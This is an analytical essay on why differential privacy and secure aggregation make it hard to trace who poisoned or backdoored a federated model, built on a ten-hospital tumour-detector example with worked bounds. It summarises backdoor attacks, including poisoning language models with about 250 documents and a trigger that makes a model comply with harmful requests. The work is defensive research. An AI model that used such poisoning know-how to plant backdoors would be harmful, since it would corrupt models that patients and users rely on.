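# Differential privacy and secure aggregation as obstacles to tracing data poisoning

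## What an investigation of a poisoned model needs, and what is hidden from it

Differential privacy and secure aggregation protect the data of people and organisations who train a machine-learning model together. Both limit what anyone can learn about one party's contribution. These limits also protect a party that uses its contribution to sabotage the model, so an investigator can be certain that the model is corrupt but have no way to establish who corrupted it.

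Joint training usually takes the form of federated learning. A central server holds the shared model and sends it to the contributors, the parties whose data is used for training. Each contributor trains the model further on its own data and returns an update, which lists the change in each of the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The raw data stays with its owner. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model and sends out the result. This is one training round, and a training run may take a thousand or more.

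### Ten hospitals and a million phones

Suppose ten hospitals form a consortium to train a model that finds tumours in scans, because none of them may show its patients' scans to the others. Months after the model goes into use, a radiologist notices that it has labelled a scan with an obvious tumour as healthy. The scan has a small bright square in one corner. The model finds the tumour when she crops the square out, and it labels other patients' tumour scans as healthy when she pastes the square onto them. She has found a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, in this case the square.

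Poisoning means supplying corrupted data or updates so that the trained model misbehaves, and planting a backdoor is one kind of poisoning. Someone at one of the hospitals could have pasted the square onto a few hundred tumour scans, labelled them healthy and trained as instructed. A more ambitious attacker could have skipped the prescribed training and computed an update designed to install the backdoor.

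*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which one compromised institution out of 20 to 50 makes a shared pathology model misclassify rare cancers. The paper's estimate that discovery would take over a year is expert judgement. By its arithmetic, if one of 50 institutions adds 250 poisoned samples to 20,000 legitimate ones, the poison makes up about 0.025% of the joint dataset, too little for anyone to notice at the time. The members also cannot easily check each other's data beforehand, because nobody can compare one source with another when the data never leaves its source, as the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) points out in its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*.

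Federated learning also runs at a very different scale. For example, a million phones might train a keyboard's next-word predictor. Chandran, Önen and Schneider cite Google's Gboard as an example of this application. Each phone holds only its own user's typing and may take part in very few rounds. Backdoors work in this setting too. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) simulated a word predictor with 80,000 participants and made it complete certain sentences with words of the attacker's choice. An attacker who sent crafted updates needed to control only 8 participants to make the backdoor work half the time, compared with 400 for an attacker who could only corrupt training data.

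If investigators trace the poisoning to a hospital, they can follow up through its contract, named staff and system logs. A wrong finding could have legal consequences for an innocent institution, and *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) cites this danger as a reason to keep false accusations rare. Tracing the poisoning to a phone may lead only to an owner who didn't know it had malware, and the keyboard's maker would mostly want to exclude the device and repair the model.

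### Whether someone poisoned the model, and who

After the radiologist's discovery, the hospitals need to determine whether someone poisoned the model and, if so, who did it. Good evidence on one question may not be good evidence on the other.

Testing the finished model can provide much of the evidence about whether it was poisoned. The hospitals paste the square onto a few hundred clean tumour scans and measure the fraction that the model now classifies as healthy, called the attack success rate. A high rate for a mark with no medical meaning is suspicious, but it may have an innocent explanation. If one hospital's screening unit happens to stamp a square on its scans, and nearly all of its patients are healthy, the model could learn to associate the square with healthy scans without anyone intending it.

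The finished model may not reveal who poisoned it. Let g₁ to g₁₀ be the honest updates of the ten hospitals in some round, and let p be the extra push that installs the backdoor. If hospital 7 is guilty, it sends g₇ + p, and the server's total is the ten honest updates plus p. If hospital 3 is guilty instead, it sends g₃ + p, and the total is the same. Both cases produce the same model, down to the last parameter, and the same holds in every later round, so no test of the released model can tell them apart.

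This argument holds with averaging alone, even without privacy technology. If the server gives bigger hospitals more weight, hospital 3 rescales its push to compensate. The argument assumes that hospital 3 could have come up with the same p. A square that exactly matches the stamp in hospital 7's radiology department would be a clue, but one from outside the model, and an attacker at hospital 3 who had seen the stamp might choose that square because it points to hospital 7.

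An investigator who wants to trace the poisoning to a particular hospital therefore needs more than the released model. The individual updates are the obvious place to look, since each one arrives at the server from a known hospital and links that hospital to a particular change in the model. The scans on the hospitals' own disks, logs, and any copies of the updates that the server kept can also help if they survive after training.

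Current methods rely heavily on the updates. The detector in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) works without the raw data, but its server sees every contributor's update. For attacks discovered only after training, *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that federated tracing methods typically assume someone stored gradient information during training.

### Traceback when nothing is hidden

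Traceback starts from observed misbehaviour and identifies the contributor who caused it. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents a traceback system called FLForensics, which can serve as a baseline for judging what privacy takes away. It assumes an honest server with access to everything except the raw data.

During training, the server saves a checkpoint every ten rounds, containing the shared model and each participating contributor's update. The investigation starts only when somebody finds a misclassified input. In the hospital case, this is a tumour scan x with the square on it, which the model gives the wrong label y, "healthy". The investigator then measures how much each contributor pushed the model towards that mistake.

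The measurement uses the loss ℓ(x, y; w), a number that is small when the model with parameters w confidently gives the label y to x. Over the whole of training this loss fell, which is why the model now makes the mistake. A first-order approximation splits the fall into pieces, one for each contributor in each round, and adding up contributor i's pieces gives an influence score:

$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t) \cdot g_{t,i}$$

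Here t runs over the saved rounds in which contributor i took part, η is the learning rate, w is the shared model in that round and g is the contributor's update. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so an update that points the opposite way gets a positive score. For a model with two parameters, a gradient of (3, −4) and a learning rate of 1, the update (−0.6, 0.8) scores 5 and the update (0.8, 0.6) scores 0. Jia and colleagues rescale every update to length one before scoring it, so that its size doesn't dominate the score.

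This score alone would implicate innocent hospitals. A screening clinic whose scans are nearly all healthy pushes the model towards "healthy" on every input, including x. FLForensics therefore computes a second score, s′, in the same way and with the same label, but for an input without the trigger, which can be an image of random pixels. The screening clinic scores high on both inputs, while the hospital that poisoned the model scores high only on the one with the trigger.

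That gives each contributor a pair of scores, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. The HDBSCAN algorithm groups the points into clusters without a preset number of clusters. FLForensics discards the clusters whose average s is not positive. It then flags each remaining cluster whose ratio of s′ to s is lower than the ratio for all the remaining clusters pooled together.

Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on four image datasets and one of tweets, with three attacks on each. Most runs had 100 contributors, of whom 20 were malicious. In 11 of the 15 combinations, the method classified every contributor correctly. In the other four, it wrongly flagged at most 3 of 80 innocent contributors (on the tweets) and missed at most 2 of 20 malicious ones (on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs). Without the score s′, it wrongly flagged 10 of 80 innocent contributors on CIFAR-10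 under two of the attacks, so the score does help protect innocent contributors like the screening clinic.

Starting from a misclassified input seems to matter a lot. FLDetector, an earlier method that looks for inconsistent updates during training, misjudged every contributor on three of the image datasets when the attackers optimised their updates to avoid standing out. FLForensics, which starts from a misclassified input, made no mistakes in those three runs.

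FLForensics did worse when the backdoor was weak. With a trigger of two by two pixels, the attack succeeded on 0.1% of inputs, and FLForensics missed all 20 attackers and flagged 10 innocent contributors. When the attackers took part only in every tenth round, the attack succeeded on 11.6% of inputs, and FLForensics caught all 20 but again flagged 10 innocent contributors. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attacker can evade traceback only by giving up most of the attack's effect. That is a fair conclusion about attackers, but the same results mean that an investigator who starts from an ordinary error may still end up with a list of flagged contributors. Jia and colleagues offer a check for this, which compares s and s′ within the suspicious clusters. It correctly identified 96% of 50 backdoored inputs and 98% of 50 ordinary errors.

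Ten hospitals may also be too few for this method. The clustering step looks for groups of at least seven, and on the one dataset with only 40 contributors, 8 of them malicious, the researchers entered everybody's scores twice before clustering. A single guilty hospital among ten would have no other culprits to cluster with, so it would have to be detected as an outlier, and the outlier threshold itself comes from the clusters. The approach might well adapt, since ten pairs of scores are few enough to inspect by eye, but the published accuracy figures do not cover this case.

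When phones train the model, the weak point is how often the server saves checkpoints. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that one participant, selected for one round, can bring the backdoor to 100% accuracy immediately. If the server saves every tenth round and the attack happens in a random one, there is a 90% chance that the decisive update is not in the record. Saving every round fixes this but requires more storage. For CIFAR-10, 150 checkpoints of a small model took up 15 GB.

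Saving updates also creates a privacy risk, because they can reveal sensitive facts about the data behind them. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder who breaks into the server after training would find all the saved updates. Even a complete archive does not guarantee accurate scores. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with ten contributors in which one inflated its measured contribution to the model's accuracy, moving from last place to second in one run.

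### What each privacy technique removes

Differential privacy is a guarantee about the training procedure. It begins with a choice of the unit of protection, which may be one record, one patient or everything that one hospital contributed. The guarantee compares any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in that unit. Changing the unit's data may multiply the probability of any outcome of training by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ:

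$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

M is the training procedure and S is any set of possible results. At ε = 1 the factor e^ε is about 2.7, and a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Training procedures usually achieve differential privacy by clipping, which scales down any contribution longer than a fixed maximum, and then adding random noise.

Differential privacy first weakens the evidence that the released model provides. If the unit of privacy is a whole hospital and ε is small, almost any resulting model would have been nearly as probable if hospital 7 had sent something harmless. This limits what any test of the model can prove against that hospital. If the unit is one patient, a hospital that altered several hundred records is much less protected.

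Whether the server sees the exact updates depends on who adds the noise. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) describes the version in which contributors add it before sending their updates. The server still receives a separate, distorted update from each hospital, and an investigator can still compute influence scores from it, though the scores are noisy. If the server adds the noise after averaging, it has already seen the exact updates and could have kept them.

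Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of contributors' updates but no individual update. Contributors disguise their updates with masks that cancel when the server adds the updates, leaving the correct sum. The released model is therefore as accurate as it would have been without the protocol, and its value as evidence is unchanged. However, the server cannot build an archive of individual updates for investigators to examine.

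FLForensics cannot work from the sum alone, because its influence score needs each g separately. The server can compute only the contributors' combined influence in a round (ignoring the rescaling to length one), which might show when the model moved towards the backdoor but not who moved it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues noted in 2018 that secure aggregation helps attackers, because the server can no longer trace an anomalous update to a participant. The server can still examine the finished model for triggers, so Blanco-Justicia and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they call attacks under this kind of protection undetectable to the server. The ten hospitals learned of their backdoor from a scan, without anybody looking at an update.

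Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server but does not limit what the finished model reveals about the data. Differential privacy does limit this, but the model becomes much less accurate if each contributor must add enough noise to hide its own update. Designers therefore often combine the two, so that each contributor adds only a little noise and the server sees only the noisy total. An investigator then has no individual updates and can learn little about any one hospital from the model. The hospitals still have the scans, but unless their contents were fixed at the time of training, a guilty hospital can replace the poisoned ones before anyone asks to see them.

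## How differential privacy limits identifying a contributor from the released model

Suppose the hospitals have no archive of individual updates and no longer trust what is on one another's disks, but still have the released model. If they trained it with differential privacy, they can calculate, before choosing a method of investigation, how much evidence it could provide against any protected unit. The calculation is simplest when the unit is everything one hospital contributed, but that choice also protects a guilty hospital most.

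### An accusation as a statistical test

An investigator who studies the model and then accuses or clears hospital 7 is carrying out a statistical test. The two hypotheses are that hospital 7 trained on honest data, in which case the joint dataset is D′, and that it trained on poisoned data, in which case the joint dataset is D. The other nine hospitals' data is the same in both. Every method the investigator could use defines a set S of models that lead to an accusation.

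The false accusation rate α is the probability that training on D′ produces a model in S, so that the investigator accuses an innocent hospital. The power is the probability that training on D produces a model in S, so that the investigator accuses a guilty one. The definition of differential privacy bounds the second probability in terms of α, so a first limit is that power is at most e^ε·α + δ.

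A second limit comes from applying the definition to the models outside S, with the two datasets swapped. An innocent hospital escapes accusation with probability 1 − α and a guilty one with probability 1 − power, so 1 − α is at most e^ε·(1 − power) + δ. Solving for the power and combining the two limits gives

$$\text{power} \le \min\left\{\, e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \delta,\;\; 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \delta - \alpha) \,\right\}$$

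The first expression matters when ε is small. When ε is large it exceeds 100%, and the second one takes over.

Wasserman and Zhou (2008) proved the first limit for δ = 0 in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) showed that a training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when every such test obeys both limits. No version of the technique can therefore keep the same guarantee and let investigators do better than these limits allow. The limits hold whether investigators search the model for triggers, compute scores or show it to experts, because any such process still defines some set S.

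The highest possible power, for δ = 0 and three false accusation rates, is as follows.

| ε | α = 0.1% | α = 1% | α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 20% | 95% |
| 5 | 15% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 0.1, an investigator who accepts a 1% risk of accusing an innocent hospital has at most a 1.1% chance of accusing a guilty one, which is barely better than chance. At ε = 1 the limit is still below 3%, but at ε = 8 the guarantee no longer rules out a nearly perfect test. *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) similarly calculates that, for a test whose two kinds of error are equally likely, the smallest possible error rate is near 50% when ε is close to 0 and almost zero once ε reaches 5.

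Even a false accusation rate of 1% may be too high. If the hospitals test all ten members at that rate, the chance of accusing at least one of the nine innocent members is up to 9%. Testing a million phones at the same rate would falsely accuse about 10,000 owners. The 0.1% column is probably closer to what an accusation with legal consequences needs, and at that rate the investigator has little chance of identifying the guilty member even at ε = 5.

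The ε to look up in this table depends on how a paper defines neighbouring datasets. The table assumes that they differ by a replacement, in which honest data becomes poisoned data. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead compares training with and without a contributor, as many papers on federated learning do. Under that definition, a replacement takes two steps, a removal and an addition, so the ε to look up is twice the published one.

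### The Gaussian form

Most private training procedures add noise from a Gaussian (normal) distribution, and a single pair of ε and δ describes their privacy guarantee poorly. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) describes the guarantee through the full trade-off between false accusations and missed culprits. For Gaussian noise, a single number μ determines this trade-off. Telling D from D′ is then at least as hard as deciding whether a single random number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1.

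The best test in that simpler problem is to accuse whenever the number exceeds a threshold. At α = 1% the threshold is 2.33, because an innocent draw exceeds that value 1% of the time. If μ = 1, a guilty draw has to land 1.33 above its own mean, which happens 9.2% of the time. In general,

$$\text{power} \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) + \mu\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. At the same α, the limit is 3.4% for μ = 0.5 and 75% for μ = 3. Dong and colleagues describe μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline and μ = 3 as basically not private.

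The two forms can give very different limits. By the conversion formula in the same paper, a procedure with μ = 1 has an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Someone who knows only ε and δ would calculate that an investigator might reach a power of about 80% at α = 1%, when the true limit is 9.2%. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) argues for publishing guarantees in the Gaussian form. A consortium that expects to investigate its own members has an extra reason to use this form, since it will want to know how strongly the model could support an accusation.

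### Choosing among ten suspects

The test above has one suspect, but the hospitals in the example have ten. They know that one of them planted the backdoor, and without other evidence, each has a 10% probability of being guilty. They want to know how far examining the model could raise that probability for any one hospital.

Let D₇ be the joint dataset if hospital 7 supplied the poisoned data, and D₃ the joint dataset if hospital 3 did. We can turn D₇ into D₃ by replacing hospital 7's poisoned data with honest data and hospital 3's honest data with poisoned data. With δ = 0, each replacement changes the probability of any given model by a factor of at most e^ε, so the two together change it by a factor of at most e^(2ε).

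The most incriminating model possible is therefore e^(2ε) times as probable if hospital 7 is guilty as it is if any one of the others is. Bayes' rule with n equally suspected members then gives

$$\Pr[\text{hospital 7 is guilty} \mid \text{model}] \le \frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon} + n - 1}$$

With ten hospitals, evidence from the model can raise the probability that an accused hospital is guilty to at most 12% at ε = 0.1, 45% at ε = 1 and 98% at ε = 3. At ε = 1, even the strongest possible evidence would leave the accused hospital more likely innocent than guilty.

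Lee and Clifton (2011), in *How Much Is Enough?*, derived a limit of this form for picking one person out of n from a noisy statistic. Laud and Pankova (2019), in *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing*, gave a version that holds for any differentially private procedure and any initial suspicion. The exponent in their version is ε times the distance between the candidate datasets, and that distance is 2 here.

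The limit depends heavily on the number of suspects. At ε = 3, it is 98% for the hospitals but only 0.04% if a million phones are equally suspect. The limit for the phones rises to 90% at ε = 8, so for a large enough ε the definition alone would not prevent an investigator from identifying one phone out of a million.

The limit applies only to what the model adds to other evidence. The model can multiply the odds that hospital 7, rather than any other given hospital, is guilty by at most e^(2ε). If access logs had already made hospital 7 as likely to be guilty as the other nine combined, the model could raise its probability of guilt from 50% to as much as 88% at ε = 1. If investigators had started with no suspicion of any particular hospital, the same model could raise that probability only to 45%.

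When δ is positive, training can occasionally produce a model that gives stronger evidence against a hospital than the formula allows. This is one reason designers choose a very small δ.

### Why real tests may not reach these limits

All these figures are upper limits. When the limit is 98%, an investigator's certainty may never come close to it, even in very simple cases.

Lee and Clifton give an example in which a school releases an average over three of four students, leaving out the one on academic probation, with noise added at ε = 2. Someone who knows all four students' figures tries to work out who was left out. When the average is of days of absence, the missing student's 10 days stand out against the others' 1, 2 and 3, and a released value of 2.2 raises the probability of the correct answer from 25% to 62%. When the average is of years of study, which are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the same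 released value raises it only to 34%. Lee and Clifton's formula gives upper limits on this probability of 73% for absences and 79% for years of study, so the released value provided weaker evidence in the case with the higher limit.

Part of the gap comes from the training procedure. The ceiling has to hold for every procedure with a given ε, but a particular procedure may allow less power than the general formula does. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies this kind of analysis to the 2020 US census, makes this point. In the Gaussian example, the procedure allows 9.2% power, while the general formula allows 80%.

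The formula's limit is also higher than an investigator can reach in practice because differential privacy protects against an opponent who knows every other hospital's data exactly and knows what the poisoned data would look like. No real investigator starts with that knowledge. If any of the hospitals could have added the same push p, the probability of guilt stays at 10% for each of them even without noise, though the formula allows 98% at ε = 3. A large ε therefore means only that differential privacy isn't what prevents the investigator from identifying the contributor.

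Experiments can show how close real tests come to the limit set by ε. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes privacy auditing, in which researchers choose pairs of inputs, run the procedure on them and measure how well an attack tells the results apart. The measured success gives a lower bound on the procedure's true ε. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) reports audits of private training in which the auditors see only the final model, as the hospitals do. In one audit, researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 language model on a dataset of conversations. For the differing examples, they used tokens (the units of text that a language model reads) that appeared nowhere in those conversations. Auditors can choose test data that leaves such a distinctive mark, but a poisoner has no reason to choose data that points back to its source, so an audit may overestimate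 how well an investigator would do.

The limits at small ε still hold. At ε = 1 and α = 1%, no test of the model can exceed 2.7% power, whatever the investigator knows about the other hospitals.

### Records, patients and hospitals

So far the protected unit has been a whole hospital, but federations of organisations usually choose a smaller one. *DP-BREM* (2023), a system for private and attack-resistant federated learning among organisations, protects a single record, because each record in its setting corresponds to one individual. *ULDP-FL* (Kato, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) protects all of one person's records across every participating organisation as a single unit, since a patient may visit several hospitals and a customer may hold several credit cards.

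A differential privacy guarantee for one user usually covers everything a suspected phone contributed, because all the data on the phone belongs to that user. A hospital holds thousands of patients' records, so a guarantee for each record gives the hospital as a whole much weaker protection.

Record-level differential privacy protects a member less when that member has poisoned several records. Suppose hospital 7 poisoned k of its records. Replacing those records one at a time turns the honest dataset into the poisoned one, and by the definition of differential privacy, each replacement changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. After k replacements the factor is at most e^(kε), so a record-level ε becomes kε for a member with k poisoned records. This result is known as group privacy.

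A record-level guarantee of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 applies to each record individually, but the protection for a hospital weakens as it poisons more records. For a hospital that poisoned 10 records, the guarantee is ε = 1, so no test with a 1% false accusation rate can catch it more than 2.7% of the time. That limit rises to 20% with 30 poisoned records and 99.97% with 80.

The allowance δ grows as well. Each replacement adds another δ, and every later replacement multiplies what has already accumulated by e^ε. The total is

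$$\delta\left(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right) = \frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}\,\delta$$

which is the form that Xie and colleagues use. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this sum passes 1 at the thirteenth record, and from there on the formula guarantees nothing.

Kato and colleagues calculated the ε that a typical private training run of 100,000 steps guarantees for groups of records of different sizes, keeping δ at 10⁻⁵. It was 2.85 for a single record, 2,100 for 32 records and 11,400 for 64. Because δ stays fixed, ε grows much faster than the number of records. The researchers say that their conversion finds a reasonable ε but not necessarily the best one, so the true values may be lower. Gaussian guarantees weaken more slowly. Dong and colleagues show that a guarantee of μ for one record becomes kμ for k records, but even a μ of 0.1, which is very private,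 becomes 3 for 30 records.

### How many records a poisoner needs

Whether group privacy still protects a guilty organisation depends on how many samples it must poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that this number hardly grew with the training set in their experiments with language models, although more clean data might be expected to dilute the poison.

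Researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models and ran every configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

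When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

If a hospital also needed 250 poisoned records, a record-level ε of 0.1 would give the hospital an ε of 25, which offers no meaningful protection. To keep the hospital's ε at 1, the consortium would need a record-level ε of 0.004. But the figure of 250 comes from language models trained without differential privacy, and a tumour detector may need more or fewer poisoned scans. Clipping and noise may also raise the number, because the chain of replacements that weakens the hospital's protection also limits what k poisoned records can achieve, as *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private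 Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) showed. A poisoner who adds more records to compensate further weakens its own protection.

Whether the guarantee covers records or patients can matter here too. If hospital 7 poisons the scans of 250 different patients, a patient-level guarantee treats them as 250 units. If it instead files all 250 scans under one invented patient, they count as one unit and the hospital keeps the full protection of ε. The hospital then has less influence on the model, because a scheme like that of Kato and colleagues clips everything under one patient's name together.

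The privacy guarantee also has a gap when each hospital adds its own noise. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) studies a scheme in which every organisation clips and adds noise during its own training, so that its updates already protect its records from the server and the other members. The guarantee covers only data that goes through this procedure. A guilty hospital that skips the procedure and sends a crafted update is not covered, while the patients of the nine honest hospitals still are.

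Differential privacy that protects individual records therefore poses little formal obstacle to identifying a hospital that poisoned hundreds of them. This may well suit a consortium that wants to protect its patients' privacy but does not need to hide its members.

### The cost of protecting a whole hospital

A consortium could still protect each hospital as a unit, for example because members don't want competitors to learn about their patients as a group. With ten members, the noise needed for this would usually ruin the model.

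Xie and colleagues describe the standard procedure. In each round, the server clips every update to a maximum length C and sums the clipped updates. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each parameter of the sum, where σ is called the noise multiplier, and divides the result by the number of contributors m.

With σ = 1 and a model with a million parameters, the noise is a list of a million random numbers, each about C in size. Its length is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about C·√1,000,000, or 1,000C. Averaging over ten hospitals divides this by ten, leaving noise of length about 100C. The useful signal is the average of ten updates, each no longer than C, so it is also no longer than C, and the noise is at least a hundred times as long.

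With 10,000 phones in a round, the server adds the same noise to the sum but divides the total by 10,000, so the noise in the average has length 0.1C. In general, for a round of m phones and a model with d parameters, the noise length is σC√d/m.

| Contributors per round | 1,000,000 parameters | 10,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100C | 10C |
| 1,000 | C | 0.1C |
| 10,000 | 0.1C | 0.01C |

As the last column shows, hospitals can reduce the noise by training only a small part of a model, but with 10,000 trained parameters the noise is still ten times as long as the longest possible signal. Length is a crude measure, because noise spread thinly over many parameters does less harm than an error of the same length in one damaging direction, but a ratio of a hundred to one still leaves very little to learn from.

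Training for more rounds doesn't change the hundred-to-one ratio. Over T rounds the noise partly cancels, so its total length grows only with √T, while the signal can grow with T. But each round also reveals a little more about every hospital, so the noise multiplier has to grow with √T to keep the overall guarantee the same, which offsets the gain.

Even this much noise, which would make the model unusable, doesn't rule out a successful accusation against a guilty hospital. An investigator who knows which direction the poison pushed the model can ignore the noise in all other directions. Along that direction, replacing a hospital's honest update with a poisoned one can move the sum by up to 2C, while the noise has a standard deviation of C. This gives μ = 2 and a power of up to 37% at α = 1%, though reaching 37% would require knowing the other nine updates exactly.

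Liu and colleagues give further reasons why protecting whole organisations suits small federations badly. When a server picks a small random sample of phones for each round, uncertainty about who took part strengthens the privacy guarantee without adding noise. Hospitals typically take part in every round, so they don't get this benefit. Members in different jurisdictions may also need different levels of privacy, which a single shared target doesn't allow. Privacy law mostly concerns the people in the records, and it may even require an institution to disclose that it takes part.

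Hospitals may also have more reason to join a federation under record-level protection than under organisation-level protection. A hospital that trains alone needs no noise under organisation-level protection, so joining could leave it with a worse model. Under record-level protection, it has to add noise even when it trains alone, and averaging with other members cancels some of that noise. Liu and colleagues tested this on classifying passing vehicles from sensor data. Without privacy, training alone worked better than joint training, but joint training could work better once every member had to protect its records.

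### Units and values of ε in use

Published guarantees vary in both the unit and ε, and the unit tends to get less attention, as *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) notes about the field in general. Some organisations publish neither. At the end of *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, Ted separately lists projects that mention the technique without documenting their parameters and unit. An outsider can't calculate any of the limits above for those projects.

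Public registries may improve this. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* presents a searchable table that includes the unit and privacy parameters of each deployment. In September 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, proposed hosting a similar database that anyone in the field could contribute to (*Now Available for Comment! A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, 2025).

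In 2022, Google reported an ε of 8.9 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for a Spanish next-word predictor in Gboard, where the guarantee covered everything that one device contributed. That ε alone would allow a test of whether a device contributed to reach 99.99% power at α = 1%. Because the guarantee comes from Gaussian noise, however, the conversion of Dong and colleagues lowers the limit to roughly 15%.

The second model is VaultGemma, which Google trained from scratch with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2, with δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, for a unit of 1,024 consecutive tokens. The poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them would fill about 410 such units. Under group privacy, ε is multiplied by the number of units, which would raise it from 2 to about 820. Although VaultGemma has the smaller ε, its guarantee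 would give a contributor of 250 poisoned documents far less protection than Gboard's gives the owner of a single phone.

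## How the same limit weakens the poisoner

Differential privacy makes it hard for an investigator to trace poisoning to a hospital because no single hospital's data can change the probability of any training outcome by much. Those outcomes include a model with a working backdoor, so the same guarantee also limits what hospital 7 can do to the model.

### A floor under the attacker's cost

Ma and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. Their attacker knows the whole training set and the training procedure and may change, add or delete up to k records, but cannot predict the random noise. A cost function C gives every possible model a score, which is low when the model does what the attacker wants. For the hospitals, it could be the model's average error on stamped tumour scans when "healthy" counts as the right answer. Training is random, so the attacker can only try to lower the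 expected cost, J. If C is never negative and δ = 0, then for honest data D and poisoned data D̃

$$J(\tilde D) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D)$$

The proof starts with one poisoned record, which can shrink the probability of any set of models by a factor of at most e^ε. This includes the set of models whose cost exceeds a given threshold. Adding up the probabilities of these sets over all thresholds gives the expected cost, so it also shrinks by a factor of at most e^ε. By group privacy, k poisoned records can shrink it by a factor of at most e^(kε).

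To reduce the expected cost by a factor of τ, an attacker therefore needs at least (1/ε)·ln τ records, and no number of records can reduce it to zero. At ε = 0.1, halving the cost takes at least 7 records, and dividing it by a thousand takes at least 70.

That last protection disappears when δ is positive. If C̄ is the highest possible cost, the floor becomes

$$J(\tilde D) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D) - \frac{1 - e^{-k\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}\,\delta\,\bar C$$

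and once the right-hand side is negative, it promises nothing. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this happens by the 93rd record, even if the clean model starts at the highest possible cost.

Ma and colleagues also built attacks to see how close a poisoner could get to the floor. The attacks pick the records that seem to matter most and adjust them by gradient descent, allowing for the noise. They tested the attacks on small regression models. With medical records of 310 orthopaedic patients and ε = 0.1, the attack pushed the model towards classifying a cluster of patients with abnormal spines as normal. With data on 1,598 red wines and ε = 1, poisoning 100 records raised the predicted quality of a chosen bad wine.

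The attacks were still much less effective than the theorem allows. In a test with 317 artificial data points and ε = 0.1, the attacker tried to steer the model towards particular parameters. The attacker's expected cost was 3.43 with 10 poisoned points and 1.20 with all 317 poisoned, although the theorem would have allowed a cost of practically zero in the second case. Ma and colleagues suggest that their attacks may have been too weak, or that the theorem may overstate what attackers can achieve because it doesn't account for how the particular model learns.

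### How many colluders a working backdoor needs

After an attack, an investigator can use the theorem's version for negative costs. If a model with a working backdoor has a cost of −1 and any other model has a cost of 0, the expected cost is minus the probability of a working backdoor. By the theorem, k guilty contributors can multiply this probability by at most e^(kε).

The limit on the investigator's power also applies to the attack's success rate, because checking whether the backdoor works is a test for poisoning. The test's power is the attack's success rate, and its false accusation rate is the probability that honest training produces the backdoor by chance (the base rate).

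Suppose the base rate is one in a million, an attack succeeds with probability 0.9, and the guarantee covers whole contributors at ε = 1 and δ = 0. The attack has multiplied the probability by 900,000, whose natural logarithm is 13.7, so at least 14 contributors must have colluded. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the minimum is 12. The table gives the minimum for other cases with δ = 0.

| Base rate | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
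|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 28 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| One in a thousand | 14 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
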